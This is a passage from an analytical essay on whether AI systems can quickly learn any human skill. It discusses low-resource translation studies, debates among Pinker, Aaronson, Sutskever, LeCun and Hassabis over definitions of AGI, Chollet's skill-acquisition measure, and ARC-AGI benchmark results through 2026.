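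Aycock and colleagues also asked which part of the book did the work. They split it into its example sentences and word pairs, which make up less than a fifth of the text, and its grammatical explanations. They then gave each part separately to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a cheaper model than the one Google had tested. Their measure, chrF++, does take word order into account:

| Material in the prompt | Into Kalamang | Into English |
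|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Examples only | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |

Adding the explanations to the examples did not improve translation into English. It seemed to improve translation into Kalamang by 3.6 points, but the gain shrank to 0.7 once Aycock and colleagues laid out the examples more clearly, with a note on each word. The scores closely followed the share of the test's vocabulary that appeared in the prompt. That would also explain why providing the explanations worked better than providing nothing, since they mention Kalamang words.

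After an hour of fine-tuning on the book's examples, a small conventional translation model translated into Kalamang about as well (34.2), although it did worse translating into English (28.6). So in this case in-context learning had no great advantage over older methods.

Explanations are supposed to make learning faster, and learning from them is part of what Valiant calls educability, but Gemini learned Kalamang mostly from examples, which is slower. Aycock and colleagues do not conclude that models can't understand books in general, and the grammar was written for linguists rather than learners.

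Shaw and colleagues found signs that the grammar book rather than the model may be the problem. They gave a linguist a dictionary and a 373-page grammar of Kanuri, an African language with about 9.7 million speakers, and asked the linguist to translate 102 sentences. Native speakers compared the results with native translations without knowing which was which. On a scale where 100 means they could not tell the two apart, the linguist scored 12 for fluency and 27 for accuracy. GPT-4.1, given the dictionary and the grammar's example sentences, scored 15 and 29. These differences are well within the margin of error, so the linguist got no visible advantage from the grammar's explanations. Both were far from competent. For example, the model translated advice to avoid people who shout in public as a remark about where meetings take place.

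Results for other languages are mixed. In a 2025 study of Manchu, *Understanding In-Context Machine Translation for Low-Resource Languages*, grammar excerpts hardly helped translation. In *Making Large Language Models Speak Tulu* (2026), a study of a language of southern India, removing the grammar from the prompt cut GPT-4o's grammatical accuracy from 82 to 58 per cent, while removing the examples barely changed it. The Tulu study measured grammar rather than translation, which probably explains much of the difference.

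Models can also learn to use such materials. In *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026) gave small models a dictionary, example sentences and grammar passages for eleven languages and dialects, and rewarded them for good translations. They then tested the models on five unrelated languages not in this training, including Kalamang. One model's average score rose from 18 to 27. Fine-tuning the same model on correct translations instead lowered its score to 9, although fine-tuning worked better than rewards on the languages used in training. The model apparently learned to use the prompt when it was trained with rewards, whereas fine-tuning improved its knowledge of particular languages. Here too, removing the grammar passages made the least difference.

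The Kalamang experiments support the second premise, since the models did more than recognise a familiar task. But the models relied on sentences that a linguist had already collected and translated, and on what they had learned from other languages.

### Pinker and Aaronson

In June 2022 Aaronson (2022) published *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, an exchange with the psychologist Steven Pinker. Pinker was impressed by GPT-3, but he thought the question of whether larger models would lead to AGI was ill-conceived, because "general intelligence" doesn't refer to any mechanism. He found most accounts of it either circular, such as "smarter than humans in every way", or mystical. If intelligence means using information to reach a goal in an environment, he argued, there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments. His example was a basketball strategy that is smart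 under professional rules but stupid under college rules.

Pinker also wrote that no logician had ever outlined a normative model of general intelligence. He overlooked Legg and Hutter's 2007 measure. But that measure doesn't include a method for building a system that scores well, so his complaint about mechanism is still partly justified.

Pinker also objected that GPT-3 needed half a trillion words, or about 10,000 years of continuous speech, while children "get pretty good after 3 years". Even a child who heard speech every minute of those three years would hear less than a three-thousandth as much. He offered this as evidence that the human mind does not work like GPT-3, and he treated the best way to build AI as a separate question.

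The comparison counts against the claim that language models learn quickly from scratch. It counts less against a model that is already trained, because developers pretrain a model only once, and the model can then use what it has learned about other languages to learn some Kalamang from a book. A child's three years also leave out whatever evolution built in. But if a new skill has little in common with anything in the training text, pretraining may not help much.

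Aaronson admitted that he had no principled definition of general intelligence. He replied with a thought experiment about an AI that says whatever Albert Einstein would say but thinks a thousand times faster. Given the physics of 1904, it would discover special relativity in a few hours. Pinker answered that searching a thousand times faster hardly matters when the number of possible theories grows exponentially, and that faster thinking doesn't shorten experiments. Aaronson pointed out that the simulated Einstein would already have Einstein's talent for finding shortcuts. That answers the objection about search but not the one about experiments, since a fast thinker would still learn slowly if it had to wait for a clinical trial.

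In a second round, *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, Pinker compared superintelligence to Superman's powers. Some machines can fly and others can see X-rays, he argued, but each uses its own technology, and no single "superpower" explains them all. Aaronson replied that a nineteenth-century sceptic of the general-purpose computer could reasonably have asked why anyone would imagine one device for talking to friends, playing music, keeping a calendar and doing difficult calculations, as if the same superpower enabled all of them.

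This answers the charge of incoherence well, because one mechanism did turn out to support all those uses. It is weaker against Pinker's practical point that even one skill, such as driving, can take years of engineering aimed at that skill. A computer is general in that it can run any program, but people had to write the music player and the calendar separately. Aaronson accepted that the sceptic's warning would have been sound advice to engineers at the start of a century of work.

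GPT-3 is better evidence for Aaronson's side than the computer is, because nobody programmed it to translate or do arithmetic. In-context learning also partly supplies the mechanism that Pinker asked for.

Events have supported Aaronson on several points. Pinker wrote that nobody was using GPT-3 to answer email or draft legal briefs except to show how well it could fake them, but such uses are now routine. Aaronson listed original mathematical proofs among the abilities to watch for by 2030, and language models have already produced some. Neither development settles whether the same method would work for every skill.

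### Skills that leave few traces in text

The argument generalizes from many skills to any skill, but those many skills are not a fair sample. Pretraining builds an ability only if that ability helps predict text. Translation does, because the web is full of bilingual pages, and so does programming, because programmers publish their code and discuss their mistakes. A welder, however, watches the molten metal and adjusts the torch several times a second. A manual may list the right settings and common faults, but hardly anyone writes down what the metal looked like just before each adjustment. A larger model would learn more from the manual, but it could not recover those unrecorded details.

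Even translation has this problem. Ruder points out that many of the world's smaller languages are mainly spoken, with no written tradition or standard spelling, so text-based tools are of limited use to their speakers.

Text can also preserve a result without the steps that led to it. A signed contract contains the agreed price, but not the moment when the negotiator decided to stay silent. Malach's theorem requires those intermediate steps, and the parity example shows how much harder learning can become without them. A model can learn a good deal about negotiation from memoirs and textbooks, but their authors can describe only the part of the skill they are aware of.

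The common objection that a model that imitates human writing can't become better than the writers is mostly mistaken. Some text records the output of things other than people, such as games between chess programs, and predicting those games perfectly would require playing as well as the programs do. Even if the objection were right, reaching the level of the best writers would be enough, because the claim is about human skills.

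Defenders can also extend the argument beyond text. Branwen's essay already cited models that learned from images and raw audio, and a robot hand that learned to adjust to its surroundings after training in millions of random variations of a simulator. If GPT-3 shows that varied experience produces general abilities, the same may well be true of video and touch. But text was unusually easy to collect because billions of people had already produced it for their own reasons. Nobody has a comparable archive of what welders feel through their gloves, so someone would have to record it or build an accurate enough simulator.

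Many jobs combine skills that are well recorded in text with skills that aren't. A model can learn much of how to calm an angry customer by email from old complaints and replies. On the phone, success also depends on tone and timing, which transcripts leave out. It may also depend on knowing which of the company's promises the warehouse keeps. If no one has written that down, a model would have to learn it on the job, as a new employee does.

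## Knowing every job or being able to learn it, 2005 to 2026

An employer expects a new employee to learn within a few weeks which of the company's promises the warehouse staff keep, not to know this on the first day. Some definitions of human-level AI likewise require only that a system can acquire the skills it needs, while others require it to have them already.

### Nilsson's employment test

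In 2005 Nils Nilsson, a leading early AI researcher, proposed replacing the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for human in conversation, with an "employment test". AI programs would pass if they could do the jobs that people ordinarily do, and he would measure progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines could do acceptably (quoted in the Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis*). His examples, which included financial examiner, roofer's helper, dishwasher, paralegal and marriage counsellor, came from an American list of more than 1,500 jobs. Nilsson showed this list to students under the heading "Can they be automated?" in *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science* (2008).

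Nilsson expected colleagues to object that the test was far too difficult. He answered by asking what they thought "human-level" meant, since humans do everything the test requires. That is true of humans as a group, but no single human does all of it.

*Evolving definitions of powerful AI*, a timeline, quotes Nilsson's preference for "general-purpose, educable systems" that can learn, and be taught, any of the thousands of human jobs. He did not want engineers to write a separate program for each one. These systems resemble Turing's child machine, which Nilsson's slides list among the approaches AI researchers had tried.

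His measure of progress does not fit this advice very well. Suppose one laboratory has written separate programs for 300 of the 1,500 jobs, and another has a single system that learned 15 jobs at a rate of one a month. The first laboratory scores 20 per cent and has 1,200 programs left to write. The second scores only 1 per cent, but if it can run 100 copies of its system and the remaining jobs take no longer to learn, it will cover all of them in about 15 months.

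### Muehlhauser's vocational exams

In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compared four possible tests for AGI in *What is AGI?* In order of apparent difficulty, they were holding a convincing conversation, making coffee in an unfamiliar house, earning a university degree, and passing Nilsson's employment test. He leaned towards the last. To make it more exact, he suggested a standard list of economically important jobs with a vocational exam for each, such as the written and driving tests for a commercial licence.

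Muehlhauser thought this a bit "unfair" because he doubted that any single human could pass the exams for a long list of jobs. But many unusually skilled people might pass nearly all of them if they could spend a lifetime training for each. An AGI would have a near-perfect memory, think faster and need no sleep, so it could presumably train itself in all the skills much sooner.

These advantages are real but limited. Not needing sleep at most triples an eight-hour working day. A perfect memory is very useful to a paralegal but much less useful to someone learning to carry tiles up a ladder. Faster thinking doesn't help when feedback is slow, and a marriage counsellor may wait months to find out whether a couple stayed together. Seeing a thousand couples at once would help more, and a program could do that by running as a thousand copies.

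Muehlhauser also gave a reason not to judge a system only by the skills it has. He imagined a "Kludge AI" that combines many specialised programs and is terrible at most tasks, mediocre at some and superhuman at a few. Individual people have much the same profile, since most of us are far above average at only a few things. But the Kludge AI might lack the ability to solve unfamiliar problems or to apply what it learned in one area to another.

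A further problem with vocational exams is that they are designed for people. Ernest Davis, writing for the OECD, points out that such exams rely on the assumption that candidates share the basic features of human intelligence. An examiner who has watched someone drive a lorry for an hour can assume that the driver would recognise a child chasing a ball, even if no child appeared, but would have to check whether a machine could. Muehlhauser's own example is Google's early self-driving car. He wrote that in the 1960s he might have taken such a car as a sign that AGI had arrived, but it relied on precise road maps that Google had made beforehand.

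### Sutskever's eager student

Patel's *Ilya Sutskever* (November 2025) is an interview with the OpenAI co-founder, who had left to start Safe Superintelligence. Sutskever thinks the term AGI caught on as a reaction to "narrow AI", such as programs that could only play chess. Pretraining then reinforced the idea of an AI that can do everything, because more pretraining made models better at nearly all tasks at once. He thinks the ideas of AGI and pretraining together overshot the target, since "a human being is not an AGI". People have a foundation of skills but lack a huge amount of knowledge, and they make up for this by continuing to learn.

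Sutskever would aim instead for something like "a superintelligent 15-year-old", a great student who knows little and is eager to become a programmer or a doctor. Once released, the system would go through a period of trial and error on the job. Patel contrasted this with a definition he attributed to OpenAI's charter, a system that can do every job a human can. Sutskever agreed that he meant a mind that can *learn* to do every job.

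Sutskever described two students to explain what current models lack. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does really well. Patel and Sutskever agreed that the second would have the better career. Sutskever thought models were a more extreme version of the first student, because companies train them on every programming problem they can find and then generate more. The difference between the students might barely show in competition results, but it would be obvious from a record of their practice.

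Sutskever also addressed the worry that people learn fast only because evolution gave them knowledge that machines lack. He thinks evolution may well explain how quickly people learn skills that depend on vision and movement. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours, but already has excellent eyesight. People are also good at learning mathematics and programming, and these are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them, so he infers that people have a better method of learning than machines do.

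This inference is plausible, but it doesn't rule out inborn knowledge, because programming draws on language, planning and the ability to keep track of objects, which are all much older than computers. Sutskever said he had ideas about the better method but could not discuss them. He guessed that a system that learns as well as a human was 5 to 20 years away.

### Copies that pool what they learn

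Patel extended the idea in the interview with Sutskever. He said copies of one model could go into different jobs, learn them all at the same time and combine what they had learned, which people cannot do because they cannot merge their minds. The resulting model could do every job in the economy, and Patel argued that it would in effect be superintelligent even if nobody had used it to improve AI software.

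Patel guessed that a new researcher at Sutskever's company becomes productive within about six months. If the model took that long to learn each job, 1,500 copies could learn the 1,500 jobs on Nilsson's list in six months, gaining 750 years of experience between them. For software that learns this well, requiring it to have the skills, rather than just be able to acquire them, would delay passing the employment test by only six months.

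Merging the copies is the difficult part, because they change in different ways when one learns law and the other learns welding. Replacing the welder with a copy of the lawyer loses the welding skill, and averaging their parameters could spoil both skills. The company could instead train one model on the records of everything the copies did, if the skills do not interfere with one another and the law firm's clients allow it.

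It could also leave the copies separate and send each request to the right specialist. That would be enough for Nilsson's test, but a lawsuit about a failed weld needs someone who understands both law and welding, or two specialists who can explain their subjects to each other.

Sutskever thought rapid economic growth was very possible, but he did not expect one model to take over every job. He argued that competition rewards specialisation, so one company's AI might become really good at litigation while others excelled elsewhere. Each company would have used a great deal of computing and experience to develop its speciality, and its rivals would not want to repeat that work. Patel answered that a company with a human-like learner could have a separate copy learn each job. Sutskever called this a valid argument but had a strong intuition that things would not go that way.

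Their disagreement depends largely on what a copy needs in order to learn a job. A rival has little reason to leave litigation to someone else if a copy can learn it with six months and a modest amount of computing, but it may have to if the copy needs records that only one company holds.

Sutskever also expected diminishing returns from copies, because people who think differently are more useful to each other than people who think alike. He was answering a question about making many copies of himself to do AI research, where the objection is a good one. It is weaker for copies in different jobs, since a year of nursing and a year of accountancy would make two copies differ.

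### LeCun and Hassabis on general intelligence

When Sutskever remarked that a human is not an AGI, Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, had already denied for years that human intelligence is general. In a 2022 post quoted in the timeline of definitions, he wrote that people overlook their own specialisation because they can only think of tasks they can grasp, which are a tiny subset of all tasks. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* reports that he again called human intelligence "quite specialized" in a February 2025 talk.

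LeCun put it more bluntly in December 2025 on the podcast *The Information Bottleneck*, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He said the concept of general intelligence made no sense because people use it to mean human-level intelligence, which is highly specialised: "We think of ourselves as being general, but it's simply an illusion."

His main example was chess. He said people are terrible at it compared with machines because they lack the speed and memory to search through many possible lines of play. He also cited Moravec's paradox, the observation that some things that are hard for people are easy for computers, and the reverse. For example, computers had been able to do calculus for decades, but robots still could not match the abilities of a cat.

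Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Universal intelligence, as Legg and Hutter measure it, means acting well across all computable environments. Hassabis accepted that, because of the no-free-lunch theorems, any finite system must specialise to some degree in what it is learning.

Hassabis's claim was about the architecture, the design that a system has before it learns anything. He wrote that, in the Turing machine sense, a general architecture can learn anything computable "given enough time and memory (and data)", and that human brains and AI foundation models are both approximately Turing machines. He also found it amazing that people invented chess, along with everything "from science to 747s", using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

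Much of Hassabis's claim depends on the word "enough". Suppose a chess program examines ten million positions a second and takes ten seconds over a move. A person with the program's instructions, a pencil and paper could carry out the same steps, but at one minute per position, a single move would take 190 years. In this sense, anyone who can follow instructions can beat Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest human player, but not within a tournament's time limits.

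The person also needs paper to record 100 million positions, because a brain has a fixed capacity. The approximate Turing machine in this example is therefore the person together with the paper, which holds most of the memory.

"Enough data" is even more ambiguous, because the data could be examples to learn from or instructions to follow. If learning means working out a rule from examples, Hassabis's statement is too strong, because Putnam's diagonal argument shows that every computable learner fails on some computable sequence, however much time, memory and data it has. If the data can include the program itself, the statement is true, since a universal machine can run any program it is given, but in that sense a laptop with enough memory is as general as a brain.

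Hassabis's statement holds for learning from examples if every program has a capped length and running time, but the learner would need an impractically long search.

LeCun's point about the tiny subset also has a weakness, because most possible tasks have no pattern and so are beyond any real computer as well as people. The Poggio Lab at MIT argues in a post that any function a computer can calculate efficiently must be built from simple pieces, and that this structure makes such functions learnable in principle. Some of them still can't be learned in practice, such as decoding RSA from examples. Even so, the fair comparison is with tasks that have a usable program, and counting all possible tasks doesn't show how many of those people can learn.

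Chess is better evidence for LeCun, because a usable chess program does exist and people still cannot match it. But LeCun compares the level people reach with the level machines reach, while Hassabis compares it with where people started. Human chess is impressive as learning, because the human brain did not evolve to play chess, yet Carlsen learned to play it extremely well, and other people have learned to design airliners with the same kind of brain.

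### The case that AGI has already arrived

In February 2026, four researchers at the University of California San Diego answered yes to the title question of their invited *Nature* comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026). They compare AI with an individual person. Since no individual knows everything or can do every task, they argue, it would be unreasonable to demand this of a machine before granting that it has general intelligence.

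Erika Johnson's university article about the comment explains its criteria for general intelligence. General intelligence needs breadth, meaning abilities in several areas such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work, and depth, meaning strong performance in those areas. It does not need a human-like design or a body. Stephen Hawking, for example, communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and nobody thought him less intelligent for it.

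Chen and colleagues then sort the evidence into three tiers:

- Turing-test level: basic literacy and adequate conversation. A separate study at the same university in March 2025 found that judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73 per cent of the time, more often than they did the actual humans.
- Expert level: gold medals at olympiads, doctoral-level problems in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
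- Superhuman level: revolutionary scientific discoveries, which very few people ever make.

They judged that leading models had reached the first two tiers. The mathematical proofs that followed later in 2026 arguably reach the third.

No human has every skill, and Sutskever concludes from this that developers should aim for the ability to learn. Chen and colleagues start from the same fact but conclude that a system with a wide enough range of skills already qualifies as generally intelligent. They list instant learning among the demands that no one makes of individual people, and they say speed and efficiency may result from general intelligence but do not define it.

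They are right that people don't learn instantly, since it takes years to become a lawyer, but learning slowly is very different from not learning at all. Most people would call someone intelligent who could no longer form lasting memories but still spoke, reasoned and solved equations as well as before. Few employers would hire that person for an unfamiliar job. Similarly, the comment could be right about the intelligence of current models without showing that they can learn a new trade.

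*Nature* also printed a reply whose title gives its main objection, *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence*. A blog post, *Turing cycles* (2026), objects more to the question than to the answer, and points out that the comment slips from "general intelligence" to "AGI". A reader who takes "AGI" to mean a system that can do most paid work could mistake a claim about the breadth of a model's abilities for a forecast about jobs.

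Some of the people who build these models treat learning as a requirement. In January 2026, Hassabis said that AGI might need one or two more breakthroughs and named learning among the gaps (Fortune, 2026). Oriol Vinyals, who helps lead Google's Gemini programme, later said that if someone had shown him today's models seven years earlier, he would probably have called them AGI. But he thought they still lacked the ability to learn from experience, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity*.

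### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

LeCun also wrote a paper with Goldfeder and two others that appeared in the same month as the *Nature* comment. They would drop the term AGI altogether. They classify existing definitions by whether a system must be able to do its tasks from the start or only be able to learn them, and by which tasks count: anything, anything important, anything humans can do, or the important things humans can do.

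They propose a new goal, superhuman adaptable intelligence. A system has it if it can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks humans cannot do. They measure progress towards the goal by how quickly a system acquires new skills. By contrast, OpenAI's definition is a system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, and they say anyone using it would have to test the system on a list of tasks that keeps growing.

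Goldfeder and colleagues expect this learning to produce specialists. A system with limited resources has less for each task as it takes on more, and training on conflicting tasks can make a network worse at both. Their slogan is that the AI that folds our proteins should not also fold our laundry. If they are right, Patel's merged copies would work less well than the same copies kept apart. But they also note that training on tasks with a common structure can improve performance on each, so experiments have to settle the question. GPT-3 was better than smaller models at both trivia and arithmetic, which suggests that extra capacity can improve quite different skills at once.

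Their proposal is closer to Hassabis's view than it might seem from the quarrel. A learner that can adapt to exceed humans at *any* task humans can do is very general across the skills that matter to forecasters, and Hassabis had already granted that a finite system specialises as it learns. They disagree partly about whether "general" should describe the learner or what it becomes.

The practical dispute is over whether language models can become such learners. LeCun has argued that their errors accumulate. If each token has a probability e of being wrong, an answer of n tokens is right with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in a thousand, a 10,000-token answer would be right only about once in 22,000 attempts. The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the model never corrects them, and the long machine-checked proofs of 2026 are strong evidence against that.

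Goldfeder and colleagues instead favour systems that learn by predicting hidden parts of their data and plan with an internal model of how the world behaves. They say their definition does not depend on this preference, and they reject the idea that any single architecture will be final.

The definition specifies how good a system must become but not how quickly, so a learner that needed ten thousand years of practice for each job would qualify, though with a very poor score. It also makes no allowance for prior knowledge, unlike Chollet's 2019 definition, which Goldfeder and colleagues consider the closest to their own. They don't define "useful", but they mention economic value and social agreement as possible standards. Someone has to choose a standard before anyone can measure how widely a system learns.

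Speed of learning may not be a single quantity either. *35 thoughts about AGI and 1 about GPT-5* compares learning to drive in a few dozen hours, working out the rule of a visual puzzle from two examples, learning a new job, and finding the trick that solves a hard mathematical problem. All of these show high sample efficiency, but it is not obvious that they are the same skill. If they aren't, a system could learn puzzles faster than any person and still learn a new job slowly. Its developers would then need something like Nilsson's list of jobs after all, with a learning time for each one.

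## Tests of how efficiently systems learn, 2019 to 2026

Goldfeder and colleagues would judge a system by how quickly it acquires new skills, without accounting for what it knew beforehand. François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, had already proposed a measure that accounts for prior knowledge in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He defined intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning the skill a system gains on new tasks relative to the prior knowledge and experience it uses. He has since helped build three tests based on this idea, ARC-AGI-1, 2 and 3. The best score by an AI model on the third rose from under 1 per cent in March 2026 to 99.9 per cent in September.

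### How to buy a skill

Someone who plays chess well can probably learn other difficult things too, because they had to learn chess. Deep Blue's skill at chess doesn't show that it could learn other things, because engineers built the chess knowledge into it. Chollet calls this "buying" skill with prior knowledge.

Developers can also give a program skill by supplying enough training data. For example, a developer could record a good action for each of a billion situations in a video game. In a new situation, the program would find the most similar one on record and copy the action. If the record were dense enough, the program would play very well. But it would be no better at learning than at the start, and it would need another billion entries for a second game.

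Chollet thought the neural networks of 2019 were much like this program. OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2, practised for the equivalent of 45,000 years and beat top players. Within days of its public release, players who were not champions found ways to beat it reliably. It could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. The comparison fits OpenAI Five well but later language models less well, since they can pick up some tasks from a few examples in a prompt. Chollet allowed that later methods might generalise better.

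### Chollet's formula

For a single task, Chollet's measure is roughly skill times generalisation difficulty, divided by prior knowledge plus experience. In slightly simplified notation, the full formula is

I = average over all tasks in the scope of [ ω · θ · Σ p(C) · G / (P + E) ]

- The scope is the set of tasks that count. Someone has to choose it, and also has to choose ω, the value of each task, and θ, the level of skill that is good enough.
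- C is a course of training that brings the system up to that level, and p(C) is the probability that the system's training goes that way. A system that reaches the level only half the time gets about half the credit.
- G is the generalisation difficulty. Take the shortest program that would have performed best in training, and add whatever the system contained at the start. G is how much is still missing from the shortest program that passes the test, as a fraction of that program's length.
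- P is prior knowledge, the fraction of the passing program that the system's starting state already supplies. Irrelevant knowledge hardly counts.
- E is experience, the relevant information that the system receives in training, as a fraction of the same length. Information counts only while it is still new to the system.

Suppose the shortest passing program has 1,000 bits and three learners all reach the required level:

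| Learner | P | E | G | G / (P + E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Slow | 0.2 | 3.8 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Well prepared | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The slow learner has a high E because it keeps failing to absorb what it sees, so the same information is still new to it the next time. The well-prepared learner needs very little experience because it started with 900 of the 1,000 bits.

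G is zero if the simplest rule that worked in training also works in the test. Chollet uses an example to show that this rule can leave out information needed in the test. A learner sees that the point −0.75 on a line is "false" and that 0.15 is "true". One of the simplest rules is that positive numbers are true, but the next point, −0.1, is also true. A learner that stored both points and gave each new point the label of the nearer one would have been right, although its program is longer.

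For jobs that resemble the training data, an employer could reasonably object that it doesn't matter why a system learns fast. If pretraining supplies nine tenths of what most jobs require, the well-prepared learner is the most useful of the three despite having the lowest score. In an unfamiliar job, its preparation no longer helps, and it has to rely on the efficiency that Chollet wants to measure. The claim that a general learner could acquire *any* human skill covers both kinds of job.

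Like the Legg–Hutter measure, the formula uses description lengths, which depend on the choice of programming language. In *On a measure of intelligence*, Gurevich (2024) points out that this is a worse problem for a ratio. If the two lengths in G are 1 and 100 bits, G is 0.01. In a contrived language that adds a million bits to every description, G becomes 1,000,001 / 1,000,100, which is almost 1. Description lengths are also uncomputable, and no program can estimate them all to within a fixed error. When Gurevich asked Leslie Valiant about the definition, Valiant answered that Chollet has a model, but it isn't clear what real-world phenomenon the model corresponds to.

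Nobody can calculate the formula, and it works better as advice to people who design tests. Chollet presented it as one useful definition among several. He advises test designers to use tasks that the developers have not seen, limit the prior knowledge that helps, and count the system's experience.

### Puzzles with a few examples

Chollet's first test, now known as ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles with coloured grids. Each puzzle has its own rule, such as "reflect the shape" or "fill every closed loop", and shows a few pairs of grids, typically three, in which the rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and gets two attempts at applying it to a new grid. Solvers should need only what developmental psychologists call core knowledge, which young children already have: objects hold together and persist, some things pursue goals, small numbers can be added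 and compared, and shapes have insides, outsides and symmetries. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) report in *ARC Prize 2025* that two people who tried the hidden puzzles scored 97 and 98 per cent.

Machines solved far fewer of the puzzles. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20 per cent by trying combinations of hand-written operations. Larger language models improved scores little until developers let models reason at length before answering, beginning with OpenAI's o1 and o3 in late 2024. CompressARC, a network of 76,000 parameters, solved 20 per cent with no pretraining. It starts afresh on each puzzle and spends about 20 minutes searching for a short description of it, a practical method related to Solomonoff's preference for short programs.

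ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with the same format but harder rules, which take people about 300 seconds to work out instead of 30. The best competition entry that year scored 24 per cent. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that the winner in December 2026 scored 91.25 per cent.

Some of this progress may come from extra practice rather than more efficient learning. Memorising published puzzles should not help with hidden ones, but a developer can have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning. Most hidden puzzles will then resemble something the model has practised. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet founded with Mike Knoop to run the tests, believes something like this happened with both sets, whether or not anyone intended it.

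The Foundation's evidence comes from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The testers gave it grids of plain digits and did not mention ARC or colours. Its reasoning still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which is the colour code of the published puzzles. Chollet and colleagues conclude that the training data contained plenty of ARC material, but they cannot say how much it helped. A model could also learn the colour code from web pages about ARC, so this is good evidence that the model was exposed to ARC material but weak evidence that it was trained on millions of puzzles.

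### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a test that is harder to prepare for. It consists of 135 small video games, 110 of which the Foundation keeps hidden. The screen is a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player can press up to five keys, click on a cell or undo the last move, and the game waits for each action. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by experimenting, then plan a way to reach the goal. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine rules from earlier ones.

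The designers tried to keep prior knowledge out of the games, which contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols such as keys or flowers. The hidden games use mostly different rules from the public ones. To check that two games are different enough, they look for a single program that solves both and is less than half as long as two separate programs. If they find one, the games are probably too similar.

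Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept it only if at least two of them finished every level. The median successful attempt took about eight minutes. The Foundation's claim that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games is true of people as a group, but a typical person would fail some of them.

The score depends on how many actions a player takes. For each level, the human baseline is the median number of actions among the people who completed it, so those who got stuck do not raise it. A system's score for the level is

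(human baseline / system's actions)²

If the baseline for a level is 20 actions and the system takes 40, it scores (20/40)² = 25 per cent. Without the square it would get 50 per cent, which the designers thought too generous. Testers stop a system at five times the baseline, or 100 actions in this example, so any level it completes scores at least 4 per cent. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the fifth has a third of the weight and the first has a fifteenth. Systems can earn a small bonus for beating the baseline on a level, but this can't make up for levels they never finish.

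The score counts only actions in the game, so a system may think for an hour between moves without lowering its score. The score also leaves out prior knowledge, so it captures only part of Chollet's formula. The games are meant to be new enough to keep prior knowledge low for everyone, but people bring years of experience with screens and buttons, and a model may have practised on thousands of similar games in training.

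The Foundation defines AGI as a system that can "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". This is very close to the claim that a general enough learner could quickly acquire any human skill, but it replaces "quickly" with "as efficiently as a human can".

### From under 1 per cent to 100 per cent

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.5 per cent, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.4, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 0.2 and xAI's Grok 4.20 0.1. Two newer models did no better that spring. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 of their attempts and found that they often identified what a key did but failed to use this to work out how the whole game worked. They also mistook new games for old ones such as Tetris or Breakout and wasted actions following the wrong rules.

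Some successes were also misleading. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of one game in 37 actions while working from the mistaken theory that a click teleported its character. The mistake did not matter on that level, but it did on the second, where Opus kept using the theory and never recovered.

The scores then rose quickly. The first column below shows scores with the same simple software for every model, and the second shows scores with software that the model's developer provides. All scores are percentages on hidden games.

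| Model | Month in 2026 | Standard | Developer's own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8 | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3 | 100 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2 | – |

Faisal gives the figures for the last two models. Fable 5.2's figure of 81.2 per cent is higher than the 79 per cent first reported in November.

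ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, with OpenAI's software and the longest reasoning setting, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer per level on average. Once a leading model has worked out the rules, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person, although ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines could finish the games.

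Astra's notes give some idea of how it did this. It invented a compact shorthand for each game to record where objects were, which cell to click for which effect, and what to do in what order. One plan reads "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", where 8 and 10 stand for coloured mechanisms. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) was pleased by this, having argued for years that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world. He thought the key question was how robust the ability is.

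Astra's result is strong evidence for the claim about fast learning. Astra learned unfamiliar games from less experience than most people need, without any change to its parameters. Sceptics can reply that the six months between the launch and Astra's result gave a developer enough time to train on many lookalike games, and nobody can tell from the score whether this happened. But the hidden games differ from the public ones, so practice on lookalikes would still have had to teach something fairly general about exploring a new game.

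### What a model may remember between moves

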